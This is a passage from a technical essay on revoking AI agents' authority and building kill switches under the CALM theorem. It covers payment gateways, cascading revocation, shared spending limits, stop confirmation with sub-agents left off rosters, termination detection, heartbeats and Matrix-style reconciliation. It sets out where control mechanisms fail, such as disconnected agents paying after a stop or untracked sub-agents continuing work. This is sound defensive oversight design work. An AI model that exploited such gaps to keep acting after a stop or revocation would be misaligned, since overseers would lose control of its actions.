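Suppose the payment gateway last received confirmation of g2 at 09:59:59, and B asks to pay invoice 118 at 10:00:03, when the confirmation is four seconds old. The gateway pays if d is five seconds and refuses if d is two. The dated statement about g2 is true in both cases. Li and Feigenbaum therefore treat the choice of d as risk management, in which a smaller d reduces the risk but requires more communication.

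They also point out that one common design does not fit this scheme. If the authority sends a notice only when it revokes a certificate, a recipient who misses the notice may go on accepting that certificate. The invoice deployment works this way, so when the payment gateway receives nothing from the authority, it cannot tell whether g2 is still active or the link has failed. Regular dated statements from the authority would let the gateway distinguish the two cases.

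Adding a date to a record does not change the effect it describes. The gateway can truthfully log that it paid invoice 118 "under epoch 7", and no later record will contradict that entry, but the supplier receives the same money whichever epoch the gateway relied on. If the system promised the clerk that B would make no payments after the authority revoked g2, a payment made after the revocation breaks that promise, and no later output can repair it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) accordingly treats an effect as a historical fact if a service accepted it before starting to refuse the old authority. The paper's protocol accounts for every such effect but does not try to undo it.

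### When a revocation reaches two of three gateways

Suppose the authority closes epoch 8 right after issuing the revocation of g2 that the payment gateway missed. The file and mail gateways have the records of epoch 8, but the payment gateway has records only up to epoch 7. The gateways would give the following answers.

| Question | File and mail gateways | Payment gateway | Could a later record contradict the payment gateway? |
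|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone revoked g2? | Yes | None received so far | No |
| Was g2 active as of epoch 7? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Was g2 active as of epoch 8? | No | Epoch 8 not received | No |
| May B pay now? | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the last question produces a conflict, and the payment gateway must answer it when B presents invoice 118. If the link recovers at 10:00:05, all three gateways will soon hold the same G and R, as designed, but this will not recover the money already paid.

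If the file gateway were cut off instead, its out-of-date copy would do no harm, because that gateway cannot make payments. The authority needs a reply only from the payment gateway to promise the clerk that B will make no more payments. A barrier across all three would make the clerk wait for two irrelevant replies. But the authority needs a complete list of the gateways that would accept g2. If the company had added a second payment gateway without telling the authority, one reply would not be enough.

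### Deciding and acting in one step

The payment gateway could query the authority about g2 before every payment. This shortens the time in which the gateway can act on a revoked g2 but does not eliminate it, because the authority may reply "active" and then revoke g2 before the reply arrives. The same problem can occur inside the gateway if the revocation arrives after one part of the program checks g2 but before another part sends the payment.

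*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) calls a system "split" if it decides in one step and acts on the decision in another, and "atomic" if it does both in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Role-based access control, in which people and programs receive permissions through roles, is normally split. In Fernandez's example, an agent with the editor role asks to write to a resource and passes the check. An administrator then removes the role, but the write goes ahead because the system has already recorded its decision.

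Open Policy Agent (OPA), a policy engine that evaluates requests for other programs, has the same problem in its standard deployment. It returns a decision, and the program that asked for it performs the action. OPA may find that some of a shared quota is left, but another request can use it up before the first program acts. Connecting OPA to a live database shortens the gap, but reading the database and acting are still separate steps, even if the program checks again just before acting.

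Fernandez proves that no split system can guarantee that every action is permissible at the moment it happens. The proof uses a three-step run in which the system approves an action, a change makes the action impermissible, and the system carries it out. It assumes that such changes can occur between the decision and the action, and that the system can neither delay nor foresee them. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since an atomic system is defined as one where nothing can come between the decision and the action. The classification applies to deployments rather than products, so a program that holds a lock from before it calls OPA until after it has acted would count as atomic, as long as the lock also prevents changes to the data behind the decision.

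Fernandez also classes Amazon's access management service as split. Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, is partly atomic because its checks are closely tied to changes in a single object but not to quotas that several objects share. The only fully atomic system on the list is Fernandez's own Agent Control Protocol.

The problem remains even with human approval. If a gateway refers a payment to the clerk and the clerk approves it, the authority may still revoke g2 before the gateway pays. Fernandez shows that the approval step must also be atomic, so the gateway must check the current permissions again in the same step as the payment.

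In CALM's terms, an atomic gateway is the single owner of the decision about how to order the payments and revocations that reach it, so once it acknowledges the revocation of g2, no payment under g2 will follow. A split gateway might acknowledge the revocation while a payment under g2 that it has already checked is still waiting to go out.

Atomicity does not help with a revocation that is still on its way. In Fernandez's model, a revocation immediately changes a single shared state, but the payment gateway has only its own copy. An atomic payment gateway would still have paid invoice 118 at 10:00:03, because g2 was active in its copy. The authority and the gateway can guarantee that no payment happens after the authority issues a revocation only if they are in contact or rely on leases and clocks.

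### Delegation that only narrows

Many designs let an agent pass on only permissions it already has. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, for example, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose an architecture in which a delegation's scope must not exceed its parent's and the chain of delegations must remain visible. Such a delegation needs no coordination if grant records never change. The orchestrator compares the scope of g2 with that of g1, and since both are fixed, no later message can make g2 broader than g1.

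A gateway can verify the whole chain in the same way, by searching for a path of grants from the authority to B in which each grant is no broader than the one before. As in deadlock detection, further grants cannot remove an existing path. Finding a path establishes that B received the permission properly, but not whether someone has since revoked a grant on the path.

The comparison also works only for permissions that can be copied without harm. The orchestrator can allow both A and B to read the invoice folder. But if it has €10,000 to spend and allows each of them to spend €10,000, each delegation is within the orchestrator's limit, while the total of €20,000 exceeds it.

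### Cascading revocation

When the authority revokes g1, the orchestrator's delegations should normally lapse too. This is easy if every agent has exactly one parent, because B then has a single path to the authority and loses its permission as soon as anyone revokes a grant on that path. No later record can restore the path, so a gateway that finds one revocation on it can refuse B without waiting for more records.

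Now suppose a payroll orchestrator also delegates payments to B, and B delegates currency conversion to another agent, C. If the invoice orchestrator withdraws its delegation, B and C should keep working for payroll. B loses its authority only if no delegation path to it remains, the same condition that makes an object garbage. A gateway that has not received the payroll delegation may treat B as having lost all authority, just as M3 at first classified reachable objects as garbage.

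Revocation is harder than garbage collection in one respect. In the garbage collection example, machines only added arrows, so "reachable" was always final. Here people can also revoke delegations, so a new revocation can contradict "B has authority", just as a new delegation can contradict "B has no authority".

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, specify exactly who should lose authority. Let G be the graph of delegations and reach(G) the set of agents that some path connects to a trusted root. Revoking a delegation e should affect the agents in

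T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}).

Revoking e should cut off only the agents whose every path used e. In the payroll example there are none, so a system that revokes everything downstream of e would wrongly cut off both B and C. A system that follows the cascade only within one organisation would fail to cut off agents elsewhere that depended on e.

A service also cannot calculate the effect of each revocation separately and then combine the results. If both orchestrators withdraw their delegations to B, B and C are cut off. Either withdrawal alone would affect nobody, because the other path would remain, so a service that calculated each one from the original graph and combined the results would revoke nothing.

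Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems, to test how often an agent has more than one parent. This happened in 13 combinations, and in 8 the sharing crossed organisational boundaries. Over 20 repetitions of each, their method preserved 320 shared agents that a simple downstream cascade would have revoked. The workflows are not a sample of what companies run, so the counts show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

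Their method lets a gateway check the result without asking a central service, but the gateway still needs complete information. It needs a signed roster of every agent that had authority and, for each agent that loses it, a signed list of every delegation that agent had received. Somebody has to declare these lists complete. Even then, the result is exact only for the revocations the gateway has received.

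Li and Feigenbaum recommend that revoking a certificate cancel only that certificate, which avoids some of this difficulty. If revoking one certificate also cancelled others for the same key, anyone relying on a certificate would need complete information about all the related ones.

If B keeps working after one orchestrator withdraws, it might also finish invoice payments under its payroll authority. Zhu and Wang therefore record which source of authority each piece of work relies on. Work that continues after a revocation must move, in one atomic step, to another source that is sufficient by itself. If B's payroll authority doesn't cover a particular invoice, B must stop that payment even though it continues other work.

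### What a gateway has to remember

A list of who currently has permission is not enough to process revocations. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, compare two histories in which the same agents have the same permissions. In the first, an agent's permission depends entirely on its manager's, while in the second the agent also has a grant of its own. If the organisation revokes the manager's permission, the agent should stop in the first history and continue in the second.

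If nobody revokes anything, the list is sufficient for N agents and one permission, and it takes about N bits. Choi and colleagues prove that with revocation, the memory needed grows in proportion to N². For ten agents, there are at least 2⁴⁵ histories that agree on who can reach whom through delegations but require different answers to some later sequence of operations. Keeping the full sets G and R is a simple way to preserve these differences.

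Choi and colleagues also distinguish two ways of handling a delegation whose issuer has lost authority. A "persistent-edge" system keeps the delegation on record, and it becomes effective again if the issuer regains authority. A "cascading" system deletes it, and so can need coordination where a persistent-edge system does not. Suppose B's permission depends only on the invoice orchestrator, and the authority revokes that orchestrator's grant at about the same time as the payroll orchestrator gives the invoice orchestrator a new one. If a cascading system processes the revocation first, it deletes the delegation to B, and the new grant does not restore it. If it processes the new grant first, the invoice orchestrator never loses authority and B keeps its delegation. Two gateways that receive the records in different orders will permanently disagree about whether B has permission, unless they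 agree on an order. In a persistent-edge system, both orders leave B with the same permission.

An agent's memory is a poor place to keep this information. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight language models short extracts from an authorisation history and asked whether a request should be allowed. The questions came in pairs with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. The models got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When they also received a trusted decision for each request, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. A gateway that keeps the records can supply or enforce that decision itself.

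### Shared spending limits

Some rules apply to the combined actions of several agents. Peter Bailis and colleagues introduced invariant confluence as a test for such rules, which database researchers call invariants. Start from a state that satisfies the rule, and let separate copies of the data make changes that each preserve it. The changes are invariant confluent if merging any two states that can arise in this way always gives another state that satisfies the rule. Writing I(s) for "state s satisfies the rule", the condition is

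I(s₁ ∪ s₂) for all reachable states s₁ and s₂.

Hellerstein proves that this condition holds exactly when the corresponding specification satisfies Lifted Monotonicity. The payroll database with two employees numbered 7 fails the test.

A shared spending limit fails in the same way. Suppose the company adds a second payment gateway and limits total payments to €10,000 a day. After €4,000 of payments, the gateways lose contact. One then pays an invoice for €4,000 and records a total of €8,000, while the other pays one for €5,000 and records a total of €9,000. Each total is within the limit, but the company has spent €13,000.

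Hellerstein lists three remedies for duplicate employee numbers: reserve numbers in advance, reject one of the new records, or weaken the rule. Rejecting one of the payments when the gateways reconnect would be too late. The company could instead weaken the rule and accept some overspending. In the worst case, each gateway spends the whole remaining €6,000, and the total reaches €16,000.

It could also reserve the money by giving each gateway an allotment of €3,000. If gateway i has the allotment aᵢ and spends sᵢ, then

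s₁ + s₂ ≤ a₁ + a₂ = €6,000,

whatever the gateways know about each other. They can pay invoices throughout a partition without exceeding the limit. Hellerstein has a similar example in which a counter that stops at 9 feeds a test for two-digit numbers. Without the cap, "no" could not be a final answer, because the count might later reach 10.

However, a gateway with an allotment of €3,000 must refuse an invoice for €3,500 even if the other gateway has spent nothing. It can request part of the other's allotment, but the two gateways must then be in contact. The giver should subtract the money before the receiver adds it, so that a lost message leaves some money unused but never lets both gateways spend it. Raising the daily limit is easy because the authority can hand out more money. To lower it, the authority must recover money from the gateways, and it cannot tell how much a disconnected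 gateway has already spent.

### Administrators who remove each other

Suppose two administrators have equal powers, and each revokes the other's at the same moment. In the strongest form of revocation that *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic* (2023) discusses, a revocation succeeds only if the person who issues it still has access. Let a mean that the first administrator keeps access and b that the second does. Each keeps access exactly when the other's revocation fails:

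a = not b, and b = not a.

When two administrators revoke each other's access, they cannot both keep it, because then both revocations would succeed. They cannot both lose it either, because then both revocations would fail. Exactly one must therefore keep access, which leaves two possible outcomes. The rule accepts either one, and no later outcome can be consistent with both, so the gateways have to choose one together or leave the choice to a single owner. If each gateway follows the first revocation it receives, some may obey one administrator and some the other.

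When two administrators revoke each other's access, designers can avoid choosing which revocation counts by changing the rule. If a revocation counts whenever its issuer had access before the dispute, both administrators lose access, and every gateway reaches that result without coordinating with the others. If administrators can revoke only people below them in a fixed ranking, the two cannot revoke each other. Jacob and colleagues leave mutual revocation outside their specification. In the messaging system Matrix, as Jacob and Hartenstein describe it, participants reconcile their authorisation decisions afterwards instead of agreeing on them in advance.

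Removing both administrators may break another rule, that at least one person must always be able to oversee the agents. This rule is not invariant confluent. Suppose the clerk and an auditor are the only overseers, and they give up the role at the same time on different sides of a partition. Each side's records still list the other person as an overseer, so each side satisfies the rule, but the merged records list no overseer.

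Adding overseers never causes this problem, so only departures need protection. The arithmetic is the same as for spending limits. With n overseers, the company can create n − 1 permits to leave and give each to a different overseer. An overseer with a permit can leave without asking anyone. The overseer without one must first obtain a permit or appoint a successor, and must contact the successor to make sure they are not leaving too.

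### Permission operations compared

In the table, "derived" marks classifications that follow from the G and R model and the arguments given with it, but that have no published proof of their own.

| Operation | Promise | Monotone? | Who must be in contact | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store and spread grants and revocations | Participants with the same records have the same state | Yes | Nobody has to wait | Derived |
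| Report that a grant is revoked | It will never be valid again | Yes | Nobody beyond the sender and recipient | Derived |
| List the active grants | The list is final | No | The gateway and everyone who can revoke a listed grant | Published for Add \ Del by Hellerstein; contacts derived |
| State that a grant was active at a given time or epoch | The statement stays true | Yes | Nobody, once the gateway has the dated record | Published for times by Li and Feigenbaum; derived for epochs |
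| Act under a grant | No action after the authority issues a revocation | No | The authority and every gateway that accepts the grant | Derived |
| Act under a grant, with an atomic check | No action after the gateway records a revocation | No, but the gateway alone decides the order | Nobody else | Need for atomicity published by Fernandez; classification derived |
| Delegate a narrower permission | The new grant is no broader than its parent | Yes | Nobody | Derived |
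| Cascade a revocation, one parent each | Everyone downstream loses the permission | Yes | Nobody has to wait | Derived |
| Cascade a revocation, several possible parents | Only agents with no remaining path lose authority | No | Everyone who can add or revoke a path | Target published by Liu and colleagues; classification derived |
| Spend from a shared limit | Total spending stays within the limit | No | All the gateways that can spend | Derived from invariant confluence |
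| Spend from separate allotments | Total spending stays within the limit | Yes | Nobody, until money moves between allotments | Derived from invariant confluence |
| Settle mutual revocations | Exactly one administrator remains | No | The gateways, or one agreed arbiter | Derived |
| Remove an overseer | At least one overseer remains | No | The overseers who might leave, unless they hold permits | Derived from invariant confluence |

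## Classifying a stop, the confirmation of a stop, and a restart

The term "kill switch" covers four operations: an agent halting because it has received a stop message, an agent continuing to work because it has not received one, someone confirming that every agent has halted, and someone restarting the agents. Under CALM, some of these operations are monotone and others are not, so a kill switch can't be classified as a whole.

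A stop is the simplest of the three operations to classify. If an agent halts whenever the messages it has received include a stop, the decision is monotone as long as nobody can cancel a stop, because further messages can't remove the one it has received. The agent can therefore halt immediately, without checking whether other agents have received the message. If a clerk and an auditor both press the stop button, their stops don't conflict.

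Continuing to work, however, depends on the absence of a stop, just as payment under a grant depends on the absence of a revocation. If B pays an invoice while a stop is still on its way, B may not have broken any of its rules. As with a revocation, the remedy is either contact between the authority and the payment gateway before each payment or a time limit on B's permission to continue.

### Five agents, one of them out of reach

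Suppose the invoice deployment has grown to five agents: the orchestrator, A, B, C (which converts currencies) and D (which pays foreign suppliers). All five are on the authority's roster. At 09:59:59 C creates a sub-agent, E, to buy dollars, and E is not on the roster. At 10:00:00 the authority sends a stop to every agent on the roster and asks each to acknowledge it. D has lost its link to the authority but can still reach the payment gateway.

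| Time | Event | Acknowledgements | Agents still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:01 | The orchestrator, A and B halt and acknowledge | 3 of 5 | C, D, E |
| 10:00:02 | C halts and acknowledges | 4 of 5 | D, E |
| 10:00:30 | The authority's time limit for replies runs out | 4 of 5 | D, E |
| 10:00:40 | D pays invoice 121 | 4 of 5 | D, E |
| 10:01:10 | D reconnects, halts and acknowledges | 5 of 5 | E |

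Let N be the roster and K the set of agents that have acknowledged. The authority reports "everyone on the roster has stopped" when N ⊆ K, and "not yet confirmed" until then. With N fixed, the confirmation is monotone, because once N ⊆ K, adding agents to K keeps it true. The authority can count replies in any order and announce the result when the fifth arrives. It has to wait until 10:01:10, which is a barrier, but the announcement will never become wrong.

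A report at 10:00:30 that all five agents have stopped would be a commitment, because it rules out D still working. The payment at 10:00:40 contradicts it. A coordinator in two-phase commit can abort early and have that decision hold, because the other machines wait for it. The authority can't do this with D, which keeps making payments regardless of what the authority announces. A correct report at 10:00:30 would be "four confirmed, D unknown", and D's acknowledgement later extends it. Zhu and Wang's protocol for checking that a revoked authority can cause no further effects also never counts a timeout as success.

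Correcting the false report later may not help. Hellerstein requires outputs to stay compatible at every step because people may act on them through channels the system cannot observe. If the clerk believes the report and pays invoice 121 by hand at 10:00:35, the supplier receives the money twice.

The count of five out of five is correct, but it does not show whether E has stopped. Adding E to the roster changes the answer from "everyone has stopped" to "not yet confirmed", so the check is not monotone in the roster, although it is monotone in the acknowledgements. If agents can create other agents, the authority needs a way to close the roster.

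One way is for each agent to acknowledge the stop with a complete list of the sub-agents it has created. The agent halts before replying and creates no more sub-agents. C's reply at 10:00:02 then lists E, and the count becomes four of six. The authority sends E a stop, E replies with an empty list, and D's reply completes the count at 10:01:10. The final report is safe even though the roster grew during the operation, because the authority makes it only when every agent on every list has replied, and by then no agent can add to the roster.

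*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls for this kind of tracking. It proposes safeguards for large networks of agents that trade services inside a controlled environment. Authorised overseers should be able to stop individual actions as well as whole agents. To interrupt distributed work, the system must reliably track every sub-process that an agent has started or delegated elsewhere. The paper does not give a protocol for meeting this requirement.

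### When every agent is idle but the work goes on

The agents above refuse all further work once they have halted. Many stops instead let agents finish work they have begun, so that an invoice, for example, is not left half processed. Agents then become idle one by one, and an agent that is still finishing may send a message that wakes an idle one.

Suppose A reports at 10:00:01 that it is idle. B then sends A a supplier's reply to check, falls idle, and reports this at 10:00:02. The message reaches A at 10:00:03 and A starts work again. Both reports were true when the agents made them, but the work had not ended. Mittal, Venkatesan and Peri give the usual definition of termination, which requires every process to be passive and every channel between processes to be empty, but reports of idleness cover only the processes.

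Dijkstra and Scholten (1979), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, solved the problem for work that starts at one machine and spreads as machines delegate subtasks. For each message that an agent receives, it must eventually return one signal to the sender. Let c be the number of signals an agent owes and d the number that other agents owe it. An agent may send a signal only if

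c > 1, or c = 1 and d = 0.

An agent therefore holds back its last signal until it has received every signal due to it. It must also keep c above zero while it still has messages to send. It always sends its last signal to the agent whose message first brought it into the work.

In the example, the clerk's program gives the orchestrator a task, the orchestrator passes part of it to C, and C passes part of that to E. When C finishes its own share, it has c = 1 and d = 1, so it cannot signal yet. E finishes with c = 1 and d = 0 and signals C. C can now signal the orchestrator, which signals the clerk's program once its own work is done.

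The scheme accounts for messages in transit, because a sender has d > 0 until the recipient has received its message and returned a signal. The links from each agent to the one that first engaged it form a tree with the clerk's program at the root. This tree includes every agent that owes or is owed a signal. When nobody owes the program a signal, the tree is empty and the work has ended. Dijkstra and Scholten also prove the converse, that the program receives its last signal within a bounded number of steps after the work ends.

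The scheme suits agents that create other agents, because it needs no roster. An agent doesn't have to remember which agents it has messaged, since the count d is enough. But the clerk's program still has to wait, and if E is cut off, the wait lasts until E reconnects. The proof also assumes that an idle agent starts work only when another participant messages it. If a timer or an outside email can wake E, E may start work after the program has received its last signal.

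*Algorithms for distributed termination detection* (Mattern, 1987) presents several methods that count messages and work even when messages arrive out of order. Suppose each agent, when idle, reports how many messages it has sent and received since 10:00. Equal totals can be accidental, so they don't prove that nothing is in transit. Say A reports first, with none sent and none received. The orchestrator then sends A an invoice, A sends B a question about it, and B reads the question and falls idle. B reports one message received and the orchestrator reports one sent. A is still working on the invoice, but the totals are equal because they leave out one message that A received and one that A sent.

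A second count exposes the mistake. Let R₁ be the total received according to the first count, and S₂ the total sent according to a second count that starts after the first has finished. Let R and S be the true totals at some moment between the two. Totals never fall, and nobody can receive a message before someone sends it, so

R₁ ≤ R ≤ S ≤ S₂.

If R₁ = S₂, all four numbers are equal. R = S means that no message was in transit at that moment, and R₁ = R means that no agent had received a message since reporting that it was idle. The work had therefore ended. In the example, R₁ is 1 and S₂ is 2, so the counting must continue. Unlike the signalling scheme, this method needs a roster, since missing a single agent can make the totals wrong.

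### Taking a consistent snapshot

Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) describes the general problem behind these examples. Machines without a shared clock cannot all record their states at the same instant, and records from different moments may be inconsistent. In the paper's example, two processes pass a single token back and forth. If an observer records the sender before it sends the token and the channel afterwards, the combined record contains two tokens. Recording the channel first and the sender afterwards can produce a record with no token. An authority that adds up the payment gateways' allotments while money is moving between them could likewise count the same money twice or miss it.

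Their solution uses markers, special messages that don't affect the work. Any process can begin by recording its own state and then sending a marker on each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there. When a process receives its first marker, it records its own state, records the channel the marker arrived on as empty, and sends out markers in the same way. It then records the messages that arrive on each of its other incoming channels until that channel's marker arrives. The method assumes that channels lose nothing and deliver messages in order. A partition holds up the markers and leaves the snapshot unfinished.

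The system may never have been in exactly the recorded state. Chandy and Lamport prove the weaker result that the recorded state could have followed from the state at the start of the recording, and that the state at the end could have followed from the recorded one. This is enough to detect stable properties, which stay true once they become true. Termination is a stable property, so if the snapshot shows that the work has ended, it has still ended when the recording finishes. If the snapshot shows unfinished work, the work had not ended when the recording began, but it may have ended since. So "ended" is a final answer, but "not ended" means only "not yet", like the ⊥ that stood for "no winner yet" in the election.

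### Restarting

A restart takes back a stop, so "the agents have stopped" is not a final answer in a system that allows restarts. Suppose the clerk stops the agents, restarts them ten minutes later, then finds another duplicate payment and stops them again. If the restart reaches D after both stops, and D follows the last message it received, D will work while the others are halted.

Chandy and Lamport mention the same difficulty with deadlock, which is not a stable property if someone can break the deadlock and resume the computation. They solve this by numbering the phases of the computation, since "the kth phase has terminated" stays true whatever happens in later phases.

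Epochs do this for agents. Work begins in epoch 1. A restart opens the next epoch, and a stop closes every epoch up to the one it names. Each agent keeps two numbers, the highest epoch it knows to be open, r, and the highest it knows to be closed, s. It works only while

r > s.

The clerk's three messages are "close 1", "open 2" and "close 2". D ends with r = 2 and s = 2 whatever order they arrive in, so it halts. If "close 2" arrives before "open 2", the late restart has no effect. Storing and forwarding r and s is monotone because they can only increase, and once epoch 1 is closed, it stays closed. The test r > s is not monotone, because the next stop can make it false again.

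Epochs don't settle what should happen when people issue a stop and a restart at the same time. Suppose the auditor closes epoch 1 without knowing that the clerk has just opened epoch 2. The agents keep running because epoch 2 is open, although the auditor wanted them to halt. If all requests go through the authority, it can put them in order, and when the auditor's stop arrives second, it can issue the stop as "close 2". The authority alone decides the order, so no further agreement is needed, but the auditor must be able to reach the authority.

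Alternatively, the designer can give stops priority over restarts. Each stop gets its own identifier, each restart lists the stops it lifts, and an agent works only if restarts have lifted every stop it has received. The auditor's stop is not on the clerk's list, so it stays in force whatever order the messages arrive in. This requires no coordination, but the clerk can't be sure a restart will take effect until everyone who could have issued another stop has replied.

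Epochs also allow a restart while D is still out of reach. Each payment request carries the epoch in which the agent issued it. Once a gateway has been notified that epoch 1 is closed, it refuses requests from that epoch, a check called a fence. With fences in place, the authority needs replies only from the gateways through which D and E can act, and it can open epoch 2 without hearing from either agent. It can then guarantee to the clerk only that old work can have no further effects through those gateways. An old agent may still be running somewhere.

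Tomašev and colleagues ask for safe ways to resume work when an investigation finds that a stop was unwarranted. They also propose automatic circuit breakers, which range from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

To resume safely, the agents need to know what they had finished. Suppose the system saves B's state just before B requests payment of invoice 122, and saves the payment gateway's state just after the gateway pays it. On restart, B's record shows the invoice as unpaid, so B requests the payment again. Chandy and Lamport also suggest using their snapshots for such saved states, and a consistent snapshot would prevent this mismatch. But it would not include payments made after the snapshot, and returning every program to an earlier state would not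 reverse those payments at the bank. The gateway therefore has to retain its own list of paid invoices and check each new request against it.

### Approvals, vetoes and partial stops

Some companies may not want one person to be able to halt everything. If a stop requires approval from two of three managers, the rule works like the election with three voters, and a gateway can halt payments at the second approval. The rule is monotone if managers cannot withdraw an approval, and non-monotone if they can. Requiring two approvals also makes stops harder to deliver, because a gateway that can receive messages from only one manager during a partition has to keep making payments, even if that manager approves the stop.

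The effect of a veto depends on what it blocks. A veto against a payment is a kind of stop, so a gateway can obey it at once. The non-monotone step is paying because no veto has arrived. A veto against a stop is more dangerous, because halting then depends on the absence of an objection. Requiring an explicit "no objection" from every manager on a fixed list makes the decision monotone, but one manager who is travelling can then delay an emergency stop. A sixty-second limit on objections ends the wait, but a late objection may contradict the decision already made. It is safer to halt immediately and have the managers debate the restart afterwards.

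A stop can also apply to one user's work. Suppose two clerks share the agents, and every task has a permanent label naming the clerk it serves. The set of clerks whose work has stopped only grows, so each agent can drop a stopped clerk's tasks as soon as it receives the stop. This is harder when clerks share a task, such as an invoice check that A is doing for both. If the rule is to halt tasks that serve only the first clerk, A has to know that no other clerk needs the check, and it can wrongly halt the check if the second clerk's message arrives late. Cascading revocation has the same problem when an agent has several possible parents.

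To confirm a partial stop, the agents can keep a separate set of Dijkstra and Scholten's counters for each clerk's request. The system can then report that the first clerk's work has ended while the same agents are still working for the second. Waiting for every agent to fall idle would delay the report needlessly, perhaps forever in a busy company.

### Halting when a heartbeat ceases

A dead man's switch reverses the default, so agents halt unless they keep receiving permission to continue. The authority regularly sends this permission in a short message called a heartbeat.

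Suppose the authority sends a heartbeat every second, and each one permits work until a stated time T seconds after it was sent. To stop the agents, the authority sends no more heartbeats. Let t₀ be the time of the last one. If an agent's clock is at most ε seconds behind the authority's, and any tool call that the agent has started finishes within w seconds, then all its work ends by

t₀ + T + ε + w.

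With T = 5, ε = 0.5 and w = 2, that is 7.5 seconds after the last heartbeat. The formula has no term for message delay because a heartbeat that arrives late still expires at its stated time. A heartbeat that never arrives only makes the agent halt sooner.

The authority can therefore conclude after 7.5 seconds that D has halted, even without a message from D. D's permission to work has expired by then, and D was built to stop when it expires. The same applies to E if E also needs heartbeats and C cannot supply them. In the earlier example, the authority could not conclude that D had halted even after thirty seconds of silence, because nothing required D to stop when it lost contact.

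An agent that stops receiving heartbeats can conclude only that the last permission it received has expired. That conclusion is final because time doesn't run backwards. The agent can't conclude that the authority has failed, because the next heartbeat may only be late. If agents resume work as soon as heartbeats return, every brief network fault ends in an automatic restart that nobody has reviewed. A cautious design keeps the agents halted until they receive a restart that opens a new epoch.

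### A consistent stop can still come too late

The main objection to using CALM for stop buttons is that emergencies require speed, which the theorem does not cover. A stop message that takes a week to arrive is still monotone. If D pays €1,000 every ten seconds, it makes seven payments in the seventy seconds before it reconnects, even though no two participants ever contradict each other about whether D has received the stop. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving some stop powers to automated overseers that can react faster than people. This would shorten the time it takes to issue a stop, but not the time the message takes to arrive.

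The classification still matters for speed, because needless coordination slows a stop. A monotone stop can take effect at each agent as soon as the message arrives. In the example, the stop takes one second to reach three agents, two seconds to reach C and seventy to reach D. If each agent halts on receipt, four have halted within two seconds. If they first waited for everyone to confirm readiness, to halt together, none would halt for at least seventy seconds.

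A deadline depends on assumptions about time, as the heartbeat does, and these can fail. A machine may suspend an agent just after the agent checks its clock and resume it a minute later, and the agent may then send a payment that its permission no longer covers. A clock may also run slower than the designer allowed for. If the payment gateway checks the deadline instead, the company has to trust the gateway's clock rather than every agent's, but the gateway must check the time and make the payment in one step.

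The time limit also causes unwanted halts. With T = 5, a six-second network failure halts every agent it cuts off. Raising T to 60 lets the agents work through most short failures, but D can then make six more payments, worth €6,000, after the authority sends its last heartbeat. The limit can differ between tools. An agent that only reads invoices could reasonably have a limit of several minutes, while one that pays them might have a few seconds.

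## Revoking without prior agreement

An authority can guarantee that nobody will act under a grant after its revocation only if it is in contact with every gateway that accepts the grant. Many designers choose a weaker guarantee so that gateways can keep working when contact fails. Each gateway decides using the records it has, and the system either corrects wrong decisions afterwards or limits how long, or how often, a gateway can make them.

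### Act first, reconcile later

*To the Best of Knowledge and Belief* (Jacob and Hartenstein, 2025) describes "eventually consistent access control", in which a participant decides on a request, carries it out, and only then compares records with the others. The practice predates the term. For example, some cash machines pay out while offline, and the bank looks for overdrafts later. Electronic door locks often keep using an out-of-date list during a network failure, because locking everyone out might also lock out the people who could repair the network.

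The main example is Matrix, a messaging system whose public network has more than 100 million users on more than 100,000 servers. A chat group in Matrix changes only through signed events, one for each message, new member or change of permissions. Every server in the group adds these events to its own copy of the history. Each event contains cryptographic hashes of the latest events its creator chose to refer to, and those contain hashes of the events before them. A server that finds a reference to an unknown event can therefore detect that it has missed something and request it from the other servers.

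The references put the events in a partial order, in which each event comes after those it refers to, directly or through a chain. If neither of two events refers to the other in this way, they are concurrent, and the history doesn't show which happened first. But a server needs a single sequence to compute who is in the group and what they may do, so it orders concurrent events by a fixed priority rule. The rule might put revocations first, or the events of people with more permissions.

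Suppose an administrator revokes a moderator's rights, and the moderator admits a new member before receiving the revocation. If revocations have priority, every server that receives both events puts the revocation first and ignores the admission. The new member is then out of the group, even though the moderator's server had already let them in.

Servers check each event twice. Before storing an event, a server checks whether the events it refers to gave its creator permission. Those events never change, so the result is final. Before executing the event, the server checks it against all events that now precede it in the full sequence. This result can change, because a revocation may arrive late and be placed before the event. Jacob and Hartenstein call the storage check "knowledge" and the execution check "belief". Revocations make the execution check non-monotone, as they do the set of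 active grants.

In another of Jacob and Hartenstein's examples, a patient, a doctor and an insurer each keep a copy of a health record. While the doctor is offline, the patient withdraws the doctor's permission to change personal details, and the doctor then changes them. When the revocation reaches the doctor's copy, the copy drops the change and restores the old details. They call this a "time travel anomaly", and software built on such a system has to handle it.

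### Participants who lie

The design also has to work when some participants are malicious. Suppose the insurer tells the patient that it will cover a treatment, but tells the doctor that it won't. Once the patient and doctor exchange events that refer to these statements, each can fetch the one they are missing. Their copies then order the statements the same way and reach the same answer. The patient and doctor also each have signed proof that the insurer made both statements.

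Backdating is harder to detect. Suppose the patient revokes the insurer's access, and the insurer then writes a statement that refers only to events before the revocation. The statement passes the storage check because nobody can distinguish it from an honest one delayed in transit. It takes effect unless the priority rule puts the revocation first.

Jacob and Hartenstein show, for a simplified version of Matrix's algorithm, that honest participants who have received the same events reach the same history, sequence and permissions, however many other participants are malicious. Systems whose participants agree in advance typically need more than two thirds of them to be honest. The result assumes that the honest participants stay connected to one another, so that every event eventually reaches all of them, but it gives no bound on how long that takes. It also covers only rules that still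 hold after separate copies are merged, which excludes a shared spending limit.

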